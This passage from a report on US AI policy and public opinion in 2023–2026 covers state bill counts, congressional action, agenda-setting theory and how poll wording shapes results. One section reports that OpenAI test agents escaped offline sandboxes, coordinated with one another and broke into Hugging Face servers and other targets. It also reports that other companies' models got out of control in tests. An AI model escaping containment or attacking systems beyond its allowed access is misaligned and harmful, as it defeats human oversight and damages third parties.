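The clearest series on AI bills in state legislatures comes from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) counts fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 1,561 by March 2026, and its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 introduced in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. These counts include any bill related to AI. A narrower count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), includes only bills about AI in the private sector. It rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, so the growth isn't a result of MultiState's broad definition.

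But introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort. States enacted 144 of the 2025 bills, and MultiState sorted them by what they require. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. Another 27 contained no mandates, such as those that set up study groups, and 22 bound only public agencies. The other 28 put specific duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI, mostly in a single profession or for a single use. Very few of the 144 laws are evidence that states had accepted catastrophic risk.

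Other organizations get different totals for the same year. Stanford HAI counts 150 laws, because it includes only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" and searches all 50 legislatures' websites for it. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University, where Brennen works, counts 159. Comparisons over time are reliable only within one organization's count. The center found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states enacting any fell from 39 to 29.

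Congress held hearings on AI but passed little AI legislation. The number of witnesses at these hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was still 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The share of witnesses from industry, whose companies would bear the cost of regulation, rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the share from academia fell from 26% to 15%.

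*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether the public or politicians paid attention to AI first. It compared about five million Twitter messages on AI from members of the public with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Public discussion of AI tended to come before congressional discussion, but only when it was about the economy, not ethics. Twitter users are not representative of the public, and the study period ended before ChatGPT was released.

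### The break-in at Hugging Face and its aftermath

Some members of Congress were frightened of AI by the spring of 2026. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April, they first discussed chatbots and sensitive government data, then fears of "destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) described similar alarm in May over a model deemed too dangerous for public release. Senator Josh Hawley told its reporter, "It's here," and called for legislation, but Congress passed none. In June, Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release.

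On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had stolen some of its data. *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни* ("In the US, fear of artificial intelligence has eclipsed wars"), by the Ukrainian news outlet Babel, reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had been testing new models with reduced safeguards in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It told agents to find a file that didn't exist. The agents found security flaws, got online, contacted one another and broke into several Hugging Face servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI took almost a week to find its agents and shut them down.

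After the attack, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to join an international effort to set clear limits on autonomous AI development. The pause letter of 2023 had instead asked the companies to restrain themselves.

OpenAI's agents also turned out to have attacked other targets in May and June, including an Australian government health statistics site. Google and Meta reported that their own models had got out of control in tests. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that colleagues sincerely believed AI might destroy humanity by the end of the decade.

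Sanders seized on Coxon's warning, as Common Dreams reported. He had already announced a bill on September 3 to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose that. The idea that AI could escape human control had embarrassed politicians ten years earlier, but by October, Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described it as a more pressing concern that had once been "the stuff of science fiction".

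The companies made some sacrifices. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. These pauses are better evidence of commitment than a signature because delays cost a company revenue. But they were short or open-ended, and each company chose the terms. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, between two of its pauses.

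Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026) described the draft on September 14 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

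The White House took a lighter approach. On September 29, the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, summarized in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. The accord is unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Also on September 29, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", on the grounds that the new term better captured the technology's promise. The order is a literal example of Blumer's view that an official plan also sets the official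 definition of a problem.

### Decisions from October to December 2026

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On December 3 its officials met the companies that had signed an AI accord, and they agreed that the companies would hire their outside auditors by December 31 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

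After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a group to draft bills and respond quickly to incidents. House Democrats also asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. The Senate's clearest legislative move on AI that autumn concerned electricity bills. On November 9 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that includes protection for electricity customers against the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

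Three bills address catastrophic risk more directly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before they release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to test models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside companies and let officials limit how quickly a developer's models improve. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

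All three would let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the September draft, none would override stronger state laws. The president opposes binding rules, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

### Whether attention followed events

The record partly supports Kingdon's account of focusing events. The biggest measured jump in congressional attention to AI came in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT was a popular product that had injured nobody. Its release made AI visible, which may have mattered more than any evidence of danger.

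The break-in of July 2026 was closer to what Kingdon described. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects the many proposals that September to fears after the incidents that developers could lose control of their models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects the breaches to pressure from federal agencies, including an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The connection is weaker in the FTC's case, because Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

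The state figures fit the theory less well, because the number of bills grew every year from 2023 to early 2026 without a disaster to explain each increase. Legislators may have been copying one another. The counts of state laws stop on July 1, 2026, two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, so for now the evidence that the break-in raised attention comes from what journalists and lawyers observed.

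Events can affect the debate over AI risk without revealing anything about AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that urgency grew in Congress in early December because of hearings on whether advanced chips made by Nvidia could have reached China through a suspected spy. The hearings gave supporters of regulation a new argument that technology executives can't police themselves, which Senator Elizabeth Warren used, but legislators learned nothing new about whether AI systems might escape control.

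### Whether attention fell once costs became visible

Downs predicted that interest in a problem fades as people realize what they would have to give up to solve it. In 2024 and 2025, people who stood to lose from AI regulation pointed out its costs. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after companies objected. Texas legislators removed most private companies' duties from a broad AI bill before passing it, and Colorado postponed the main deadlines of its law against discrimination by algorithms until mid-2026.

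However, attention mostly held up. States introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024, and witnesses kept testifying before Congress. Politicians still treated AI as a problem, but they chose remedies that required less of the industry, such as disclosure instead of audits. Downs did not distinguish between a loss of attention and a weakening of remedies, but in this case remedies weakened while attention mostly continued.

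Even that isn't quite a fair test of his theory, because the costs that came to light fell on developers and perhaps on California's tax revenue, and almost no household has yet paid directly for AI safety. The reversal in Washington also coincided with a new president who wanted to outpace China, which is enough to explain it even if the public was not disillusioned.

The later revival doesn't settle the matter either. By the autumn of 2026, models had become more capable, several had attacked real targets, insiders had resigned, voters were angry about data centers and an election was close. All of this happened at once, in one country, so we can't tell what would have happened without the break-in or the election. Comparing states or countries that differed in only one of these respects would tell us more, but such cases may be hard to find.

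### Who promoted the issue

Observers disagree about why catastrophic AI risk reached public debate and government agendas. Some think that politicians and journalists were responding to evidence. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* ("Huge teams with gigantic budgets are working on the destruction of humanity"), a digest of the world's press, quotes a Der Spiegel writer who admitted that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as an attempt to get publicity by frightening people. He changed his mind because swarms of AI agents had carried out illegal attacks that nobody controlled.

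Before the attacks, a December 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute had already found improvement in some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control. The House of Lords Library briefing that cites the report also says that nobody knows how fast such capabilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them, and that experts disagree about when loss of control will become a significant risk, if it ever does. The break-in resolved some of this uncertainty, because the agents did use the capabilities they had, but stealing data is still far from causing human extinction.

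Evidence alone doesn't explain the timing, however. AI systems kept improving through 2025, when the federal government lost interest in regulating them. Press reports can't show whether incidents became more common, because a year with more reported incidents may only have had more reporters looking for them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that its figures, which come from news articles, probably cover only a subset of what happens.

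Critics of the industry offer another explanation. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues that technology companies persuaded the press to spread doomsday claims with little basis in reality, although he thinks that hasty adoption of AI could kill people in other ways. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson instead warned, according to Baker Botts, against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors.

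These critics can point to much organized promotion. Company heads signed the extinction statement, and politicians such as Sanders now cite the fears of the people building AI as their best evidence. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. In Britain, Lord Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help with his speech. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a Labour member of Parliament introduced the bill, with little chance of its passing.

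The companies' conduct only partly fits the theory that they spread fear to win rules that shut out competitors. On that theory, OpenAI and Google might have been expected to welcome SB 1047, but they fought it. They were happier with an accord that recognizes the danger and imposes little burden on them, which is harder to reconcile with the view that their warnings prove good faith. Profit explains the employees' warnings less well. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, and a person who gives up money to deliver a warning probably believes it, though he could still be mistaken.

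Promotion and evidence could both have helped put AI risk on government agendas. Advisers and campaigners whom donors had funded for years had proposals and contacts ready when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The campaigners might still be waiting for a hearing if the break-in hadn't happened, and legislators might have treated it as an ordinary computer security matter without their work.

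## What opinion polls show about concern and priority

Several pollsters questioned Americans about AI within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. The share who accepted AI as a problem was 91% by one measure and about 1% by another, mostly because the types of question differed. In a closed question on concern, pollsters name a danger and ask how worrying it is. In a rating, they ask how important an issue is, usually one issue at a time. In a ranking, respondents put a list of issues or fears in order. In an open question, pollsters name no issue, so respondents have to bring up AI themselves.

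### Closed questions on concern

Quinnipiac University Poll reported on September 30 that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac described the danger as something future AI systems "could potentially" do, so a person could be somewhat concerned about it while thinking it very unlikely.

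Answers of this kind are also hard to interpret because people who call extinction concerning may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it, as Elsey and Moss (2023) noted in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. In an April 2023 survey for the think tank Rethink Priorities, they asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. About 72% worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. A YouGov poll around the same time found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Many people were evidently willing to call the danger concerning without thinking about it much from day to day.

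Polls also find lower percentages when they ask how large a risk is instead of how worrying it is. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. If this sample was similar to Quinnipiac's, more than half of those who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival did not think the risk was high.

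The gap is smaller on questions about pace. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down, so 77% favored some kind of restraint. On September 24–28, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked how fast AI was developing. The Associated Press reported that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Quinnipiac's option to stop included a reason, which might well have persuaded people who had no view of the pace.

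### Ratings of importance

When people rate the importance of several issues, we can compare AI with other concerns, but nobody has to choose among them. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on October 8, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and three points ahead of the environment, while the economy led with 84%. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. The average across issues was 51%, which puts AI below average.

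The same voters felt more strongly about data centers. Sixty-one percent disliked political leaders who support building them nearby, including 43% who disliked such leaders a lot, and only 8% liked them. A candidate could therefore lose votes over a data center even in a district where few people care much about AI policy.

Two AP-NORC results show that the priority people give AI depends on what it is compared with. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when the center asked registered voters that autumn about the next Congress, only about 4 in 10 made new AI laws a high priority, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About 8 in 10 wanted Congress to lower the cost of living, and 7 in 10 wanted it to end the war with Iran. The question about human control appeared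 among other goals for AI policy, such as protecting workers and competing with China, so respondents didn't have to weigh it against the cost of living. Some may also want AI under control but doubt that Congress can write an effective law.

### Rankings against other issues and fears

AI's place in a ranking depends on what else is on the list. Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about what frightens them. In its spring 2026 data, AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and AI had never been in the top ten before.

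Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck based on online surveys, ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, although it had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year. Blue Rose listed AI as an issue on its own, whereas Chapman listed dangers, and its two highest AI items each combine AI with something Americans already fear: a broken political system or a failing economy.

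When Elsey and Moss asked in 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which also ranked below climate change and asteroids. The order may have changed since the incidents of 2026, but the gap between that 4% and the 46% in YouGov's poll shows how much lower concern about AI can look when people have to pick one danger.

### The open question

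Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. 1% gave answers in the category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology". People could name more than one problem, and the September answers add up to 133%, so AI would have counted even if they named another problem first.

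Voters didn't volunteer AI as a major campaign topic either. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports what 2,779 registered voters said in July they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%. AI was not among the topics Pew listed, the least common of which was named by 4%.

| Type of question | Pollster and date in 2026 | Result for AI |
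|---|---|---|
| Concern about human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% concerned, 38% very concerned |
| Pace of development | AP-NORC, September | 64% say too fast |
| Importance to vote | Pew, October | 44% say very important; 11th of 16 issues |
| Ranking of issues | Blue Rose, January | 29th of 39 |
| Most important problem, open | Gallup, September | 1% name technology |

One percent of a typical Gallup sample is about ten people. For a simple random sample of 1,000, the 95% margin of error on that share is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.6%. Gallup's real margin is somewhat wider. In spring 2026 it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone and gave a general margin of four points, while the formula above gives 3.1. Widening the margin on the 1% share by the same ratio makes it about 0.8 points.

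A figure this small is hard to interpret. Gallup rounds to whole numbers and prints an asterisk for anything under half a percent. Technology went from an asterisk in July to 1% in August, just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which looks like a reaction to the news. But the change could be as small as from four people to five. Polls this size would often miss even a true doubling from 1% to 2%, because the margin of error on the difference between two of them is about 1.1 points. Ten people are also too few to compare Democrats with Republicans or the young with the old. Combining a year of monthly polls, or about 12,000 interviews, would cut the simple margin of error to below 0.2 points.

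The technology category is also an imprecise measure of concern about AI. Someone who says that AI is taking people's jobs may be counted under unemployment, and someone angry about electricity bills under the cost of living. But a complaint about children and their phones could count as technology without having anything to do with AI. The share who had AI in mind could therefore be higher or lower than 1%.

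A low score on Gallup's question doesn't show that people are unwilling to spend money on a problem. National security, crime and the environment each got 1% in September 2026 as well, and governments spend heavily on all three. People tend to name what is going badly, so they may not think of a problem that an army or a police force already handles tolerably. The score can also change quickly, as it did during the financial crisis, when the share naming any economic problem rose from 17% in January 2007 to 86% in February 2009. If AI began to cause hardship on that scale, Gallup's figure would probably rise within months, but it would give little warning of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

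### How wording changes the answers

A poll question can prompt people by raising an idea they might not have thought of. In March 2026, 52% of Blue Rose's respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Taken literally, the second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Naming AI as the cause probably made the loss easier to imagine.

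The way a question describes AI can have a much larger effect. Monmouth University asked Americans in January 2023 about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss found 48% expecting more good than harm. They suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people picture a hostile machine, though their own question also offered more finely graded answers. Blue Rose also got inconsistent results from two questions about optimism. When it asked about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

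Some changes of wording make little difference to poll results. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, randomly varied whether a statement was about AI, robots or both, and agreement hardly changed.

In the poll, 82% of respondents agreed that the technologies "require careful management". It is hard to see why anyone would disagree. Agreement bias also inflates such results, because some people agree with almost any statement, especially on a subject they haven't considered. A pollster can measure this bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If majorities agree with both statements, neither result is strong evidence of public opinion.

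When a poll makes people choose between two statements, the wording can favor one of them. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid development despite the errors. Few people favor errors, and someone who believed that faster progress would save lives had no option that said so.

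A poll's sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicize. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, hired YouGov to survey 1,001 Americans in 2023. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2023) ("How much people dread artificial intelligence"), adds that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This wording is nearly identical to a statement that scientists and company heads had signed a few months earlier. The institute's director told the press that Americans wanted policymakers to step in.

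Blue Rose has a different interest, since its deck also reports how much videos about AI raise support for Democrats and recommends populist economic messages. Zhang and Dafoe had funding from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, whose money has also paid for AI advisers in Congress.

The institute's sponsorship doesn't seem to have shifted the answer on pace much, since its 72% is close to the 77% for stopping or slowing in a poll by Quinnipiac, a university with no campaign on AI. The 70% agreement with a statement about extinction deserves more suspicion, because the wording invites agreement and the 4% in Elsey and Moss's poll that same year points the other way.

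### The trend since 2018

Concern about AI was already common before ChatGPT. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, 34% expected them to be bad for humanity and 26% expected them to be good. The 34% includes the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible extinction.

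The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, 54% of 1,819 adults told Quinnipiac that AI would threaten humanity and 31% that it would help. Respondents in 2023 were making a prediction, while the 73% in 2026 were expressing concern about a possibility, which is easier to do, so the 19-point difference does not show that fear rose by that much. The 72% who wanted AI slowed in 2023 and the 64% who said it was moving too fast in 2026 also answered different questions, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell.

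Polls show change reliably only when they repeat the same question. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 polls, when millions of people first used ChatGPT.

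Quinnipiac found a later increase in concern. In April 2025, 44% of 1,562 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Barron, 2025, *Quinnipiac Poll*), and in September 2026, 53% did. Quinnipiac described the September result as little changed from March 2026, so most of the nine-point rise happened before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in may still have made people more afraid of losing control of AI, but a question about daily life is a poor way to detect that fear. A question about human survival, asked in the same words before and after July, would be a better test.

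### Party, age and experience with AI

In Pew's polling, the overall share of people more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but the parties have moved in opposite directions. The share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and independents who lean Democratic, and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, where the share rose 18 points, and conservative Republicans, where it fell 14.

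Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI threatened humanity, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In a YouGov poll for the Economist on September 18–21, 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Many voters may be taking their view from Trump, but the shift began before he returned to office, and about half of Republicans still say AI is moving too fast.

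Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share for any of 12 subjects. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Even a very worried voter has little reason to base their vote on AI if they see no difference between the candidates.

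Differences by age depend on the question. Pointer reports that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, against 60% of those 60 and over. Yet Blue Rose found people aged 18 to 34 the most optimistic about AI's future development, with 47% optimistic and 36% pessimistic, while those 65 and over were slightly pessimistic on balance. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted the slower approach, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Young adults may expect AI to turn out well eventually but still think it is arriving too quickly for people looking for a first job.

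Chapman's survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Marketplace's correspondent said he couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or enthusiasts use it more. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar pattern in 2018, when 58% of people with programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without. If using AI reduces worry, concern about AI in daily life should fall as more people use it. In Pew's surveys, that concern hasn't fallen since 2023, although far more people now use AI, so any such effect must be small or offset by something else.

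### Outside the United States

Europeans responded much like Americans to the statement that robots and AI require careful management. In a 2017 European Union survey that Zhang and Dafoe used for comparison, 88% agreed, compared with 82% of Americans a year later. Europeans' views of AI also followed familiar patterns, with 67% of men and 54% of women positive, and people who struggled to pay their bills more often negative. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they show only that the wish for some control isn't new or limited to the US.

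People in parts of Asia view AI much more favorably. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the US. Ipsos conducts the survey online, and its samples in China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, but the gap is large even allowing for that. Someone can enjoy today's products and still fear what later systems might do, so these results don't show that people in China dismiss catastrophic risk.

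The best international evidence on priority comes from an open-ended question that Gallup asked in 107 countries between March and October 2025. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorted the answers into 12 broad categories. In the median country, 23% named the economy, 10% work, 8% politics and 7% safety. AI was not among the leading concerns, but the interviews ended before the incidents of 2026. With about 1,000 people interviewed per country, a share of 1% would also be as uncertain as in the US.

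The same study suggests that AI would face the most competition from economic concerns in poorer countries. A median of 38% of people in low-income countries named an economic problem, including food or shelter, against 21% in high-income ones, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb's *Gallup*. Nigeria, Zambia and Egypt were among the countries most worried about the economy. But AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) put Ireland in the same group, with 57%, because housing there has become so expensive. In Britain, adults under 35 were 20 points more likely than those 55 and over to name an economic problem. Even in wealthy countries, people who can't afford a home may have little room to worry about AI.

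## What people say when the question names a cost

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without giving anything up. Some surveys therefore mention something people would have to sacrifice, such as faster progress, a lead over China or their own money. Answers are better evidence of commitment when the sacrifice is definite and falls on the respondent. Most surveys on AI mention a vague sacrifice, or one that somebody else would make.

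### Safety "even if"

Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people favored AI safety standards "even if" they might slow AI development, and 86% were in favor while 9% were opposed. When the same poll asked about establishing national guardrails for AI without mentioning a drawback, 91% called them important. The prospect of slower development seems to have put off very few people.

But many respondents may not have seen slower development as a drawback. In that poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those leaders might want development to slow down anyway, and would then count the slowdown as a second benefit.

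Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. They first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered the principles with a drawback attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

Naming a drawback made little difference to support for the most popular principles. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 87% called accountability for AI's harms important even if it created liability risks for companies, and 86% said the same of verifying that systems are safe even if it slowed innovation. Asking people to choose between two approaches had more effect. Child safety was "very important" to 90%, the highest share for any principle, but Fathom found respondents split between requiring companies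 to verify a product's safety for children before launch and letting them release it sooner and monitor it afterward.

Support fell furthest when the question involved giving up national control. In Fathom's survey, 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) until its risks are better understood. Only 47% supported international cooperation on it, and Axios reports that this fell to 34% if the US would have to give up control. That 13-point drop is far too large to be sampling error in a survey of this size.

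Fathom also made people choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, and they preferred coordination by 49% to 41%. This is compatible with the 34%, because someone who dislikes both options has to pick one in a forced choice but can decline to support a single proposal. Supporters and opponents of a treaty can therefore each quote a figure that favors their side.

Some of Fathom's items mentioned increased costs for taxpayers, the closest the survey came to presenting a cost that respondents would pay themselves. Fathom's summary gives percentages for the liability and innovation items but not for the taxpayer items, which would have better tested respondents' commitment.

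Many American politicians argue that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters about that trade-off in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might let China take the lead. More Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. Swartz doesn't say how large the overall majority was, so it could be narrow or wide. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, a majority chose stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted the US to stay ahead.

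People would risk losing the lead to China but refuse to cede control, possibly because losing the lead was only a potential result of rules that Americans would still write, while ceding control would give foreigners a say. Differences in how the surveys framed the choice may also explain part of the gap.

### The alternative matters as much as the cost

A forced choice measures support for one option relative to another, so changing the second option can reverse the result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the result can change. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and paired the same bans with different alternatives.

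| Proposed ban | Alternative on offer | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

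An advocate could truthfully report that 63% of voters would ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could just as truthfully report that only 21% would. The institute's finding that 73% chose a data center with guardrails over one without them also calls for caution. Respondents couldn't refuse both, so the finding doesn't show that people would welcome a data center.

The guardrails in the data center questions included safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. They didn't address noise, water or electricity bills, yet they reduced support for a ban by 19 points. Some opponents of data centers may object to AI itself more than local campaigns suggest. The long list of protections may also have reassured people who didn't look closely at what it covered.

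Pollsters often name a cost that falls on companies. In one Blue Rose question, which Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites, 58% of voters agreed that government's top priority should be funding new jobs and basic needs for displaced workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits from AI. Few voters would notice that loss unless they own a lot of shares. Fathom's item on liability has the same weakness. People readily support spending other people's money, so their answers are evidence of commitment only if the question names a cost they would bear themselves.

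### Choosing between packages of policy

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people two policy packages and ask which they prefer. A computer randomly sets several features of each package. One person might compare a safety rule written by the government with an innovation rule written by companies, and the next might see the same rules with the authors swapped. Over thousands of choices, the other features balance out, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a package's chance of being chosen. Respondents don't have to explain their reasons, which they may not know.

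The largest such experiment on AI regulation covers seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each. Their packages had three features:

- The objective was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
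- The authors of the rules were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied either nationally or internationally.

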